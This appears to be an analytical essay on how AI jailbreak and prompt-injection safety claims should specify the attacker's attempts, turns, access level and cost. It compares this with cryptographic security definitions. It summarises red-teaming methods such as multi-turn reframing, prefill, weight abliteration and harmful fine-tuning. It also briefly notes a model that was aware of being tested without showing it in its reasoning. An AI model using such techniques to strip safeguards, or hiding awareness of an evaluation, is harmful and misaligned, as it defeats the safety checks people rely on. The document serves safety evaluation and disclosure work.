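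More turns let an attacker build up context and rephrase a refused request. In Anthropic's tests on election-related misuse, Mythos 5.1 declined nearly every prohibited request sent as a single message. In adversarial conversations of several turns, it responded appropriately 90% of the time (±5 percentage points). One user asked for a list of political supporters with made-up identities and kept reframing the request. The model kept refusing, but along the way it described how to compile such a list.

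VentureBeat reports a much larger effect in Promptfoo's tests, where the jailbreak success rate against GPT-5.2 rose from a baseline of 4.3% to 78.5% in multi-turn scenarios. The article doesn't state the number of turns, the number of attempts per goal, or whether the attacker in the multi-turn test adapted to the model's replies. If it did, some of the eighteenfold increase is due to adaptation rather than conversation length.

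Cisco (2026), a report on 15 models, proposes that developers publish success rates from paired test regimes and review by hand any model whose two rates differ by more than 15 percentage points. A pair that isolates the effect of turns would use the same attacker, goals and number of messages in both tests. For example, the attacker could send ten messages as ten separate attempts in one test and as a single ten-turn conversation in the other. None of the results above comes from such a comparison, so they don't establish how much the number of turns matters on its own.

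Turns are also harder to count than they seem. The toolkit that Timm and colleagues built for FAR.AI can insert made-up earlier turns, including replies in which the model appears to have already complied, so the attacker sends only one message but the model sees a longer conversation. In Anthropic's automated audits of Opus 4.5, the auditing model could rewind a conversation and retry a turn, so a five-turn transcript might omit dozens of discarded replies.

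### Work done before the test

Shade's count of 200 attempts per scenario does not include its training. For the coding test, Gray Swan trains the attacker on the 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it unchanged against the new model on the same scenarios. The attacker is therefore already well adapted to the scenarios before its first counted attempt, but it has had no training against the new model.

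IPI has a similar history. It builds on a public competition in which people wrote injections against leading models (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Gray Swan removed duplicates and kept the attacks that worked on several models, which left 1,130 in the first version. "One attempt" on this benchmark therefore means one use of an attack that had already worked on several models.

Anthropic notes that models used as targets in the competitions tend to do worse on the benchmark because people tailored the attacks to them. This gives a new model an advantage unrelated to its safeguards, and Anthropic now leaves the targeted models out of its comparisons.

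How many attempts a real attacker gets depends on the attack. In Anthropic's example, an attacker sends one malicious email to a thousand inboxes, and it reaches every AI agent that summarises them. If the chance of success averaged 0.1% per inbox, the attacker could expect one success, however unevenly the risk was spread. The single-attempt success rate is the useful figure for this attacker. The success rate within k attempts better describes the threat from someone with one valuable target and time to try many variations.

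Anthropic calls its tests deliberately permissive. Real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking, and every further attempt makes detection more likely. These are fair reasons not to read 78.6% as a forecast. They are weaker when attackers can buy an account for the same product and practise on it, because only the finished attack then reaches the victim's system.

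### Putting a price on the attack

A dollar cost can combine turns, attempts and development queries in one measure. FAR.AI's leaderboard estimates what an attacker would spend, on average, to find one universal jailbreak by testing random combinations of known techniques. Timm and colleagues estimate about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Given the share of combinations that worked on each model, this implies roughly $4 to $5 per combination tested, though the full calculation also corrects for jailbreaks that largely duplicate one another. For cyber misuse alone, the estimate for Grok 4.5 was $24.

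Where the search found nothing, the estimate is a lower bound. If 1,000 independent trials produce no successes, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker would have to test more than 300 combinations on average. The figure of over $14,000 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is a similar lower bound. The real cost could be much higher, or there could be no working combination to find.

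A price suits universal jailbreaks particularly well, because attackers can reuse them and a count of attempts per goal would overstate the work involved.

The price per jailbreak still depends on who is searching. If the experienced tester's combinations cost as much to test as random ones, their 77% success rate against Grok 4.5 would cut it from $58 to less than $5, plus the tester's pay. FAR.AI acknowledges in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that its headline figures assume a low-effort attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, and that they measure how hard a jailbreak is to find, not what anyone would pay for one. According to Timm and colleagues, other ways of estimating the cost change the amounts but not the ranking of the models.

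Prices also change for reasons unrelated to security. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced lower prices than for the 5.1 models. The same number of queries of the same length would cost an attacker less, even if the new models were just as hard to break. A safety claim that gives the cost of an attack in dollars should therefore also give the number of queries.

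### What a rule should ask for

A disclosure rule that covers only the number of turns is too narrow. A developer could state that number accurately and leave out whether the attacker had one attempt, 200 attempts or a month of practice. The number of attempts is more informative, but the rule also needs to address whether the published rate is the share of attempts that succeeded or the share of goals with at least one success. Developers that run repeated attempts have the data for both rates and could publish both, as Anthropic did for Opus 5.

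The measured success rate also depends on when the tester stops. Suppose an attack always works on one goal and never works on another, with a limit of ten attempts each. If the tester runs all 20 attempts, 50% succeed. If the tester moves on after the first success, there are only 11 attempts, and 9% succeed. The model and the attacker are the same in both cases, and the attacker reaches one of the two goals each time. Human testers often work until they find something or run out of time, so claims based on their work should also have to state why they stopped.

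A report of total effort has to include the work done before the test, in queries, hours or money, and name the models the attacker practised on. Developers will find this the hardest item to supply, since nobody may have counted the tries that went into attacks collected from a public contest. Writing "unknown, from a public competition" would still let readers know that the first attempt in the test drew on earlier practice.

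An entry for the Opus 5 computer-use result could read: "The attacker completed all 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, with up to T turns per attempt. Of these attempts, 0.54% succeeded, all in one scenario. The attacker had already trained on these scenarios, using Q queries." Anthropic's account of the test gives all of these details except T and Q.

If a regulator defined a minimum attacker by attempts alone, the requirement would be easy to check, but tests that met it could still produce very different results. The two computer-use tests of Opus 4.5 would both have met a minimum of 200 attempts, yet one produced a rate of 0% and the other 78.6%.

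## What the attacker can see and control

Two attackers with the same skill and the same number of attempts can have very different access to a model. One might only be able to type into a chat window, while the other has downloaded the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) and can change how the model works.

Nasr and colleagues define three settings by what the attacker sees. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the model's design and weights, can observe its internal states, and can calculate how a change to the input would affect the output. In the two black-box settings, the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs, which are either the finished text alone or the text plus the model's probability for each possible next word.

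These settings leave out much of what an attacker can control. For example, a customer who retrains a model through a company's fine-tuning service changes the weights without seeing them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers this better because it separates the attacker's knowledge (white-box, grey-box or black-box) from the attacker's capabilities. The three capabilities that matter most here are query access (sending inputs to the model), resource control (changing documents or web pages that the model will read) and model control (changing the model's weights).

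### From a chat window to the weights

| Level | What it adds for an attacker | Where an attacker finds it | NIST capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat | Messages to the model, with the company's instructions and filters in place | Apps such as claude.ai | Query access |
| Programming interface | A system prompt (standing instructions) of the attacker's own, and automated queries | Developer services such as Anthropic's | Query access |
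| Prefill | Control over the first words of the model's reply | Several companies' interfaces, and any model run locally | Query access |
| Output probabilities | Signs of progress while the model is still refusing | Some interfaces, and any model run locally | Query access |
| Fine-tuning | Further training that can weaken refusals | Some companies' fine-tuning services, and open-weight models | Model control |
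| Weights | Direct edits to the model, and freedom to run it without outside filters | Open-weight models such as Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS | Model control |

The order is only approximate, because a product can offer one level without those above it in the table. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, outside users of Opus 4.6 and later models can write their own system prompts but generally can't prefill part of a reply. A developer should therefore list the kinds of access the attacker had instead of giving a single number.

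NIST's taxonomy is a reasonable candidate for a common standard. It has been final since March 2025, though NIST plans to correct an error in it. But four of the six levels count as query access, so a rule would have to subdivide that category. NIST also treats knowledge of the defences as part of white-box access. If a rule already requires a statement of what the attacker knew about the defence, it should keep that knowledge separate from access, since an attacker with only a chat window may have read a full description of the filters.

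### The same model at different levels

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, compared three levels of attacker access on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. They sent harmful requests as plain prompts, then with a prefill, and then after "abliteration", an edit to the weights that removes an internal signal linked to refusal. They repeated the test on two versions with extra training against tampering: SEAM, which is meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model, and TAR, which trains the model against simulated tampering.

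| Version | Plain prompt | Prefill | Edited weights | Edited weights and prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5% | 10% | 97% | 99% |
| SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% | 88% |
| TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% | 43% |

Part of the jump in the third column comes from extra attempts. Kuo and colleagues tried 96 edits on each request and counted a success if any of them worked, whereas the prefill was one fixed sentence. On SEAM, a single edit succeeded only 4% of the time when chosen at random, but 84% of the time when chosen after trials on a validation set. Most of the effect of weight access therefore remains at one attempt if the attacker has prepared. The TAR results are less dependable because, on another set of requests, the paper gives TAR's rate for the same full search as 33% in one place and 77% in another.

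In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) sent each of 179 harmful requests 115 times with prefills and 115 times without. Without prefills, the share of requests that got at least one harmful reply varied widely across six large open models, and was 83% for DeepSeek-R1. With prefills, the share approached 100% for nearly all of the models and was 75% for the most resistant, Qwen3-Next Thinking.

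Prefill barely helped in the first study but nearly always worked in the second, probably because the studies used different prefills as well as different numbers of tries. Kuo and colleagues used a generic phrase of agreement. In Struppek and colleagues' tests, phrases of that type succeeded on an average of 19.6% of requests across the six models, compared with 73.7% for the best strategy.

An attack's success also depends on which part of the reply the attacker controls. On GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, prefills in the model's reasoning succeeded on 25% of requests. Prefills that made it skip the reasoning succeeded on at least 99%, but they also lowered its accuracy on a mathematics test by 10 to 54 percentage points. A prefill written specifically for this model succeeded on 92.2% and lowered its accuracy by only 4.8 points.

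Struppek and colleagues also tested copies of three models whose weights other people had edited to remove the safeguards. The edited copies of GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3-Next Thinking answered 98.3% and 78.2% of the harmful requests, respectively. Prefill attacks, in which the attacker controls the start of the reply, got about as many harmful answers from these two models but took many more tries. The quality of the answers may differ, however. A judge model rated the edited copy's answers better in 92.2% of comparisons for Qwen3-Next Thinking, but rated the prefilled answers better in 86.9% for GPT-OSS 120B.

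### Models whose safeguards users can remove

A company that runs its own model can add filters outside it, but anyone who runs an open-weight model locally can switch such filters off. That leaves only the protection from the model's own training, which attackers can also undo.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters by changing their weights or internal states. They tried 40 settings for each combination of attack and model, and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%. Every model, including five versions with added defences, then scored above 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1.

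Hossain and colleagues also cite a review by Casper and colleagues on how well tamper-resistant models withstand hostile fine-tuning. Researchers who design these defences often report that they survive thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but when other teams attacked them, the best lasted only several hundred. A safety claim therefore needs to state how much effort the testers put into the attack and how they adapted it to the defence, as well as that the attacker had the weights.

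Fine-tuning services give customers of closed models a limited form of the same power. The companies screen the training data, but Hossain and colleagues describe attacks that get past the screening, for example by mixing a little harmful data into a harmless set. Even fine-tuning for an innocent purpose can weaken a model's refusals.

Evaluators can accurately state how much access their test attacker had, even when anyone who downloads the model has more. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested eight models for MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks. They specify that the attacker controls only a single prompt and can't access the weights or the system prompt. Unsafe responses rose from 11.08% with plain requests to 18.65% with jailbreaks. But all eight models are open-weight, so real attackers can also write the start of the model's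 reply (prefill) and edit the weights. For such models, results from prompts alone apply to people who use the model through someone else's app, not to those who download it. A disclosure rule should therefore ask for both the access that the test attacker had and the greatest access that the developer gives the public.

### Access in prompt injection

The levels above don't fit prompt injection, because the attacker may never send the model a message. The attack depends instead on which of the agent's inputs the attacker controls. NIST classes this as resource control. The disclosure should name the input, such as a web page, an email or the result returned by a software tool, and state how much of it the attacker can write.

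A safety claim should also state whether the attacker knows what task the user has set and can see what the agent does. Someone who plants text on a public web page usually can't watch the agent work, unlike the participants in Nasr and colleagues' contest. The harm also depends on what the agent can do. Anthropic warns that injections are especially dangerous when a model can both read private data and act for the user.

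The way testers count attacks can assume something about the attacker's access. In its browser test, Anthropic divides the number of successful injections by the number the model viewed. This excludes injections on pages the model never opened, so the success rate applies to an attacker who has already put text where the model will look.

Access to the model can still help an attacker prepare a prompt injection. If the agent runs on an open-weight model, the attacker can practise on a private copy before planting anything. An entry for prompt injection therefore has to cover both the input the attacker controls and any access to the model beforehand.

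### The system that the testers attacked

Test results depend on the developer's setup as well as the attacker's access level. The same weights can produce very different figures depending on the instructions and filters around them. For example, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different levels of safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, has classifiers that block requests in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5 goes to vetted partners with the relevant safeguards lifted.

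Anthropic's browser tests show how much the configuration matters. The attacker had ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios, and the models used extended thinking. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Model | No added safeguards | Safeguards deployed at the time | Updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
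| Mythos 5 | 29.7% (71) | 6.5% (25) | 0% (0) |
| Mythos Preview | 5.9% (19) | 2.0% (8) | 0% (0) |
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% (81) | 0.5% (5) | 0.08% (1) |

Without safeguards, Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 were about equally vulnerable, but with the deployed safeguards, attacks succeeded 13 times as often on Mythos 5 as on Opus 4.8. All three figures for Mythos 5 are correct. The 0% figure, for the updated safeguards, was the least relevant to users in June because Anthropic was still planning to deploy them.

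The system prompt can matter as much as a filter. In simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5 responded appropriately 58% of the time (±14 percentage points) through the API without a system prompt, and 96% of the time (±6) with the system prompt used on claude.ai. A developer who builds on the model without similar instructions gets a rate closer to 58%. However, claude.ai is not always safer. In conversations testing child safety, the older Sonnet 4.6 did better through the API without a system prompt (92%) than on claude.ai (85%).

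The name Fable 5 does not fully describe the system an attacker faces, because when the model's classifiers block a request in Anthropic's apps, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. This happened in more than half of the conversations in one set of misuse tests, so the results partly measure Opus 4.8. By default, the API blocks the request and returns the category of the refusal, which gives an attacker a hint about which filter to get around.

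Testers may also attack a different model from the one the safety claim covers. In a public bug bounty, participants attacked Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to those on Fable 5. Anthropic reports that about 100,000 attempts, which it equates to roughly 1,000 hours of work, produced no universal jailbreak. The safeguards used the same classifier as Fable 5's, but the probe that screens the model's internal activity was a separate one, trained on Opus 4.8. Fable 5 itself received 2,000 submissions in a private contest, none successful. The entry describing the bug bounty's attackers could read: "The attackers wrote their own system prompts and used a coding tool. They had no API access and could not rewind a conversation after a block. They attacked Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar, but not identical, to those on Fable 5."

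Prefill shows why the disclosure should cover both the access used in testing and the access attackers have to the deployed model. Anthropic's automated auditor can insert complete harmful replies into a conversation as if the model had written them. Mythos 5 was about as susceptible to this as Sonnet 4.6, and more so than Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic distinguishes this from starting a reply and letting the model finish it, a more powerful technique that it has closed to outside users. A figure labelled only "prefill" could refer to either technique.

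### What outside testers need

An outside tester with less access than a real attacker can miss attacks that the attacker would find. Anthropic acknowledges this limit in its bug bounty, where participants had no API access and so couldn't run highly automated attacks. Anthropic's own automated attacker, which could go back after a block and split a task into smaller pieces, got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short cyber tasks.

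Whether testers need more than query access depends on what they are looking for. Nasr and colleagues think that gradient-based attacks, which require white-box access, are still unreliable, and they generally recommend attacks that work directly on text. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, developed a jailbreak for single cyber requests within a few hours of getting access to Fable 5's safeguards. Neither result suggests that finding jailbreaks requires the weights.

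The case for deeper access is stronger when a model may behave differently because it recognises a test. Anthropic gave the institute output probabilities that the public can't get, and the institute used them to make its scenarios more realistic. Mythos 5 then never mentioned the possibility of a test in scenarios where it started from scratch. But when asked directly, it could still tell the institute's scenarios from real use about as well as before. Anthropic's study of the model's internal states found that it was sometimes aware of testing when its written reasoning didn't show it, which a tester who sees only text would miss.

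### Stolen weights and insiders

The developer of a closed model could object that a figure for weight-level attacks is irrelevant because customers never receive the weights. The objection is right for ordinary misuse through the product. Putting a 97% figure from edited weights next to a 2% figure from the deployed service would mislead readers about what a customer can do.

But some attackers are not customers. Anthropic thinks a highly sophisticated state actor making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5's biological capabilities without the safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights, though it does not believe such actors are currently prioritising this. Insiders may not need to steal anything, because developers keep versions without harmlessness training for their own tests, and an employee who can use one would face few refusals. Someone who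 takes over a vetted partner's account for Mythos 5 would avoid the added safeguards that Anthropic has lifted for that partner, but would still face the model's own refusals. In a coding test with no added safeguards, Mythos 5 refused 90.25% of malicious requests.

A weight-level attack success rate would still add little for a closed model. Hossain and colleagues broke every model they tested. Those models were much smaller than Mythos 5, but there is no good reason to assume that refusals would survive in a stolen copy. It is more useful to know what the model can do without safeguards and how well the developer protects the weights. A closed developer could meet the requirement with one sentence: "This figure assumes that the attacker does not have the weights or access to an internal version." An open-weight developer can't make that assumption, and should have to publish a weight-level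 result or state that it has none.

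## How cryptography writes the attacker into the claim

Cryptographers have for decades stated the attacker they assume when they make a security claim. A claim about an encryption scheme specifies what the attacker is trying to do, what information they can ask for and how much computing power they have. If any of these is missing, the word "secure" has no definite meaning, because one attacker may need only an afternoon to break a scheme that another couldn't break in a billion years.

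The oldest part of the convention concerns what the attacker knows. In *La Cryptographie Militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that security must depend only on the key, and that designers should treat everything else about the system as public knowledge. An army can replace a stolen key overnight, but replacing a system whose design has leaked takes far longer. By this standard, a static test of an AI defence would be weak evidence of security, because it only covers attackers who don't know about the defence.

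### What the attacker can ask for

Encryption turns a readable message, the plaintext, into a ciphertext. Cryptographers rank attacks by what the attacker can get besides the ciphertext they want to read (the target).

| Attack | What the attacker gets | How this could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Ciphertext only | Encrypted messages | Tapping a line |
| Known plaintext | Some messages together with their ciphertexts | Messages that open with a standard greeting |
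| Chosen plaintext | Encryptions of messages the attacker picks | A public key, with which anyone can encrypt |
| Chosen ciphertext, non-adaptive | Decryptions of ciphertexts the attacker picks, until the target arrives | Borrowing a decryption device over lunch |
| Chosen ciphertext, adaptive | The same, but also after the target arrives, for anything except the target itself | A server that reacts to every message it receives |

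In the standard definitions, each attacker also has the powers of those higher up the table.

### The indistinguishability game

To turn these descriptions into exact definitions, cryptographers imagine a game between an attacker and a referee. For public-key encryption and the strongest attacker in the table, it goes as follows:

1. The referee generates a public key and a private key, and gives the attacker the public one.
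2. The attacker submits any ciphertexts they like, and the referee returns the decryptions.
3. The attacker picks two messages of equal length.
4. The referee flips a coin to choose one of the two, encrypts it and hands over the ciphertext.
5. The attacker may ask for more decryptions, but not of that ciphertext.
6. The attacker guesses which message the referee encrypted.

The full game defines IND-CCA2. Removing step 5 gives IND-CCA1, the non-adaptive version, and removing steps 2 and 5 gives IND-CPA, the chosen-plaintext version.

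The attacker's task is deliberately easy. They only have to tell which of two messages they chose was encrypted, without finding the key or reading an unknown message. RSA, a widely used public-key scheme, fails even the chosen-plaintext version if the sender adds no random padding, because the same message then always produces the same ciphertext. The attacker can encrypt "yes" and "no " with the public key and check which result matches the ciphertext. But if the key is large enough, no known practical attack on the same scheme lets an eavesdropper recover a long random message.

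Blind guessing wins half the time, so cryptographers score an attacker by how much better they do than that:

advantage = 2 × Pr(correct guess) − 1

An attacker who is always right has an advantage of 1, one who guesses blindly has an advantage of 0, and one who is right 51% of the time has an advantage of 0.02. Some authors leave out the doubling.

Early definitions described how an attacker's advantage shrinks as keys get longer, which doesn't help an engineer who has to choose a key length. In the 1990s Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway, with several colleagues, developed an approach called concrete security, which puts numbers in the claim. The claim takes the form "no attacker who runs for at most time t and makes at most q queries has an advantage greater than ε", where a query is one request to encrypt or decrypt something. Koblitz and Menezes (2019) name the same quantities in *Critical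 Perspectives on Provable Security* when they explain how to define an attacker. The claim needs all three because, for example, an attacker with unlimited time could try every key.

### A worked limit for AES-GCM

AES-GCM, a method of encryption that protects much of the traffic on the web, gets slightly weaker with every message sent under the same key. Günther, Thomson and Wood (2026), in *Usage Limits on AEAD Algorithms*, a draft for an internet research group, collect the formulas that engineers need to decide when to change keys. For an attacker who chooses the messages and tries to distinguish the ciphertexts from random data, the formula is:

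advantage ≤ (s + q + 1)² / 2^129

Here q is the number of messages and s is their total length in blocks of 16 bytes. In the draft's example, an application wants to keep the advantage at or below 2^−50, about one in a quadrillion, and sends messages of up to 128 blocks. Then s is at most 128q, and:

(129q + 1)² / 2^129 ≤ 2^−50

129q + 1 ≤ 2^39.5

q ≤ 2^32.5, or about six billion messages

Günther and colleagues state several assumptions that the result depends on. AES must behave like an ideal cipher, and the sender must never reuse a nonce, a number that should be different for each message. With a 128-bit key, the attacker must also be limited to 2^78 trial encryptions on their own computers. If the application sends ten times as many messages, the bound on the attacker's advantage rises a hundredfold, because the formula squares the total.

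The limit changes with the attacker's goal. If the attacker wants to forge a message instead of reading one, the same target allows 2^64 attempts against AES-GCM, but only 8,192 against AES-CCM-8, a method with a shorter authentication tag. The limit also depends on the number of keys, because an attacker who needs to break only one of many keys has more chances. Günther and colleagues therefore forbid engineers to apply the six-billion figure to systems with several keys, and give separate formulas for those. According to Koblitz and Menezes, the classic definitions were all written for a single user and left this problem out.

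Günther and colleagues leave the acceptable limit on the attacker's advantage to each application. The target for TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections, is an advantage of less than 2^−60 in the single-key case.

### Bleichenbacher's attack

In the 1990s, web browsers and servers set up encrypted connections with SSL, the predecessor of TLS. The browser chose a random secret, padded it according to the PKCS #1 standard, encrypted it with the server's RSA key and sent it. The server decrypted the result and checked its format. If the format was wrong, it sent an error message and closed the connection.

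Bleichenbacher's 1998 paper *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard* showed that a server's error messages were enough for an attacker to decrypt RSA messages. Cryptographers already knew that an attacker who could get decryptions would defeat plain RSA, but Bleichenbacher recounted that many people regarded this as "only a theoretical weakness" because servers don't hand out decryptions.

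RSA turns a message m into the ciphertext c = m^e mod n, where n and e make up the public key. The attacker records c, picks a number s and sends the server c × s^e mod n, which decrypts to m × s mod n. A correctly padded message starts with the bytes 00 and 02. If the server accepts the altered ciphertext, the attacker learns that m × s mod n starts with those bytes too, which confines it to a known range:

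2B ≤ m × s mod n < 3B, where B = 2^(8(k−2)) and k is the length of n in bytes

Each acceptance rules out most of the remaining values of m. The attacker uses the answers so far to choose the next s, and repeats this until only one value is left.

In the worst case that Bleichenbacher considered, about one random number in 364,000 has the right format. The attack needs roughly three such numbers before the remaining range is small enough to search efficiently, so he estimated about 2^20 queries, or one million, for a 1,024-bit key. His test runs took between 300,000 and two million queries. The attacker never has to find the private key, so the difficulty of factoring n, on which RSA's security rests, gives no protection.

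Bleichenbacher reports that Hal Finney checked three SSL servers and found that two revealed enough information for the attack to work. One of the two did extra checks but sent different error messages depending on which check had failed. The SSL documentation did not clearly specify what servers should do.

Cryptographers already used the word "adaptive" in two senses. Bleichenbacher used it for an attacker who bases each query on earlier answers. In the games above, an adaptive attacker is one who can still make queries after receiving the target, and even a "non-adaptive" attacker can base each query on earlier answers. Cryptographers avoid confusion by defining the attacker through the steps of the game rather than the label.

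Version 2 of PKCS #1 introduced OAEP, a different padding scheme based on work by Bellare and Rogaway. Bleichenbacher's attack doesn't work on it, but Koblitz and Menezes describe another attack, found by Manger in 2001, that used error messages or timing to learn why a server had rejected an OAEP ciphertext. TLS kept the old padding for compatibility and relied on servers to hide whether a message was correctly formatted, which many failed to do. Nearly twenty years after Bleichenbacher's paper, researchers found that products from nine vendors and open-source projects, including Cisco and IBM, were still vulnerable. They used the attack to sign a message with the private key of facebook.com. TLS 1.3, published in 2018, removed this use of RSA. *Crypto Groundhog Day* (2022) expresses hope that this has finally ended the attack.

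### The attacker in NIST's post-quantum call

When NIST called for encryption that could withstand quantum computers, it treated Bleichenbacher's type of attacker as the normal case. The call's *Security (Evaluation Criteria)* asked for IND-CCA2 security in general-purpose encryption. When estimating a scheme's strength, designers could assume that the attacker gets decryptions of at most 2^64 chosen ciphertexts. Schemes that use each key only once could aim for the weaker IND-CPA standard. For digital signatures, the attacker could see signatures on up to 2^64 messages of their choice and then had to forge a signature on a different message. NIST said these definitions specified what it would consider "a relevant attack", but it did not require proof that a scheme met them.

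NIST also had to specify how much computing the attacker could do, and found this harder. It first planned to give each of five levels a classical and a quantum strength. In October 2016, after many comments on the draft, Perlner (2016), in *NIST request for feedback on measurement of security*, acknowledged that the agency had defined quantum security "a little oddly" and asked for more feedback. The final call instead compares each scheme with a well-understood cipher or hash function. The last column below shows where NIST later placed the three versions of ML-KEM, the encryption standard that resulted.

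| Category | Breaking the scheme must be at least as hard as | Estimated classical operations | ML-KEM version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finding a 128-bit AES key | 2^143 | ML-KEM-512 |
| 2 | Finding two inputs with the same 256-bit hash | 2^146 | None |
| 3 | Finding a 192-bit AES key | 2^207 | ML-KEM-768 |
| 4 | Finding two inputs with the same 384-bit hash | 2^210 | None |
| 5 | Finding a 256-bit AES key | 2^272 | ML-KEM-1024 |

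The quantum estimates for the same cipher vary with how many operations the attacker's machine is assumed to carry out one after another, which NIST calls MAXDEPTH. Finding a 128-bit AES key takes about 2^170 / MAXDEPTH quantum operations. If the machine can run for about a year at the speeds engineers expected at the time, MAXDEPTH is 2^40 and the attack takes 2^130 operations. If MAXDEPTH is 2^96, the upper limit NIST considered plausible, the attack takes 2^74, although NIST warns that the formula may understate AES's security when MAXDEPTH is that large.

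Each team also had to supply a full specification, which satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle. NIST's *Algorithm Specifications and Supporting Documentation* requires teams to state the expected security strength, analyze known attacks and describe the scheme's advantages and limitations.

The resulting standard, NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Key-Encapsulation Mechanism Standard* (2024), known as FIPS 203, states only that ML-KEM "is believed to satisfy" IND-CCA2. It assigns each version of ML-KEM a category based on the best attacks known. ML-KEM contains a simpler encryption scheme, K-PKE, which was not meant to face an active attacker and does not meet IND-CCA2. NIST forbids using K-PKE alone, so a product that does so can't meet the standard. NIST also warns that following the standard doesn't guarantee a secure implementation.

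Even here the disclosure is incomplete. FIPS 203 refers readers to another NIST document for the definitions of its security categories, but Ounsworth (2024), in *security category reference*, pointed out on NIST's forum that the cited section doesn't define them. Readers had to go back to the call for proposals to find the definitions.

### Attackers outside the model

A side-channel attack uses information that leaks from a device or program while it runs, such as timing, power consumption or error messages. Most cryptographic definitions assume the attacker has no such information. NIST's call lists resistance to side channels only as a desirable extra. When PQShield (2026) evaluated ML-KEM for Japan's cryptography programme, CRYPTREC, it covered proofs, the computing resources known attacks need, and side channels separately. A good result on one is little evidence of a good result on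 the others.

Koblitz and Menezes describe repeated attacks on TLS that exploited this gap. In 2001 Krawczyk proved that the protocol's way of combining encryption with a check for tampering was secure, but his model left out the padding. Two years later, Canvel and colleagues recovered plaintext by using a server's response time to tell whether it had rejected a message because of its padding or because of the tampering check. TLS 1.1 removed most of this timing difference. In 2011 Paterson and colleagues proved the revised method secure, but warned that their result assumed servers never reveal why they reject a message. In 2013 AlFardan and Paterson used the remaining timing difference to break the revised method.

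The stated assumption didn't prevent the last attack, but readers could see from it exactly which attacker the proof didn't cover. Krawczyk, by contrast, had assured users that current implementations were safe. Koblitz and Menezes doubt that any formal model could cover all side channels, and recommend specific countermeasures instead.

### A precise claim that was wrong

SIKE, another candidate in NIST's process, had a clearly stated attacker, but the estimate of what that attacker could do was wrong. Its designers offered four versions, aimed at categories 1, 2, 3 and 5. In slides from a later talk, Castryck and Decru (2023) recall that the best general attacks on the underlying method, SIDH, took exponential time even on a quantum computer. NIST advanced SIKE to the fourth round on 5 July 2022.

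By the end of that month, Castryck and Decru had broken it. Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, reports that their program broke the category 1 version in less than an hour and the other three in about 2, 8 and 20 hours. A later version of the paper, *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, gives a time of about ten minutes for category 1 on a single core. The attacker did not need a quantum computer or any decryptions.

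Stating the attacker made SIKE's failure impossible to dispute, though it did nothing to make the scheme secure. A category 5 scheme is supposed to be as hard to break as AES with a 256-bit key, and nobody could argue that an attack taking a day on an ordinary computer was unrealistic. Anthropic's argument with the researcher who claimed to have broken Fable 5 had no such agreed threshold.

A threshold can also show that an alarming result is not a break. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the branch of mathematics behind ML-KEM, with results found by an internal Claude model. One describes a new quantum attack on ML-KEM and on ML-DSA, NIST's related signature standard. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports the assessment of a new panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group. Even against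 the lowest security levels, the attack would take far more than 2^1000 operations. NIST's classical estimate for category 1 is 2^143, so the attack does not break either standard. The panel expects researchers to improve the attack, but considers it an open question whether it could ever become practical.

Much less was disclosed about a second set of discoveries. Two days after the papers appeared, the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum encryption faster. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography and the NSA's call* (2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic then confirmed the agency was responding to weaknesses unrelated to the four papers. The companies said these weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. But they did not disclose which algorithms are weak, whether an attacker would need a quantum computer or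 what an attack would cost, according to BagheeraAltered's *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where* (2026). They are withholding their methods to avoid helping attackers, which is reasonable, but outsiders can't work out who could exploit the weaknesses. As of 5 December, nobody had publicly demonstrated a practical break of any encryption in use.

### What a proof is worth

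A security proof usually shows that anyone who wins the game could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is hard. In *Another look at "provable security"* (2007), Koblitz and Menezes argued that presenting such results as theorems often misleads people. In their 2019 paper, they added that non-specialists take "proof" to mean certainty, even though the result depends on the definitions and assumptions. They prefer the word "argument".

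In 2009 Lindell published what he called a rigorous proof that Bluetooth's method of pairing devices was secure. Nine years later, Biham and Neumann broke the method with an attack that gave them the key 25% of the time. In Lindell's model, the devices checked both coordinates of the elliptic-curve points they exchanged, but real devices checked only one, so his proof applied to a slightly different system. Testing one AI model, Opus 4.8, to support a claim about another, Fable 5, has the same problem.

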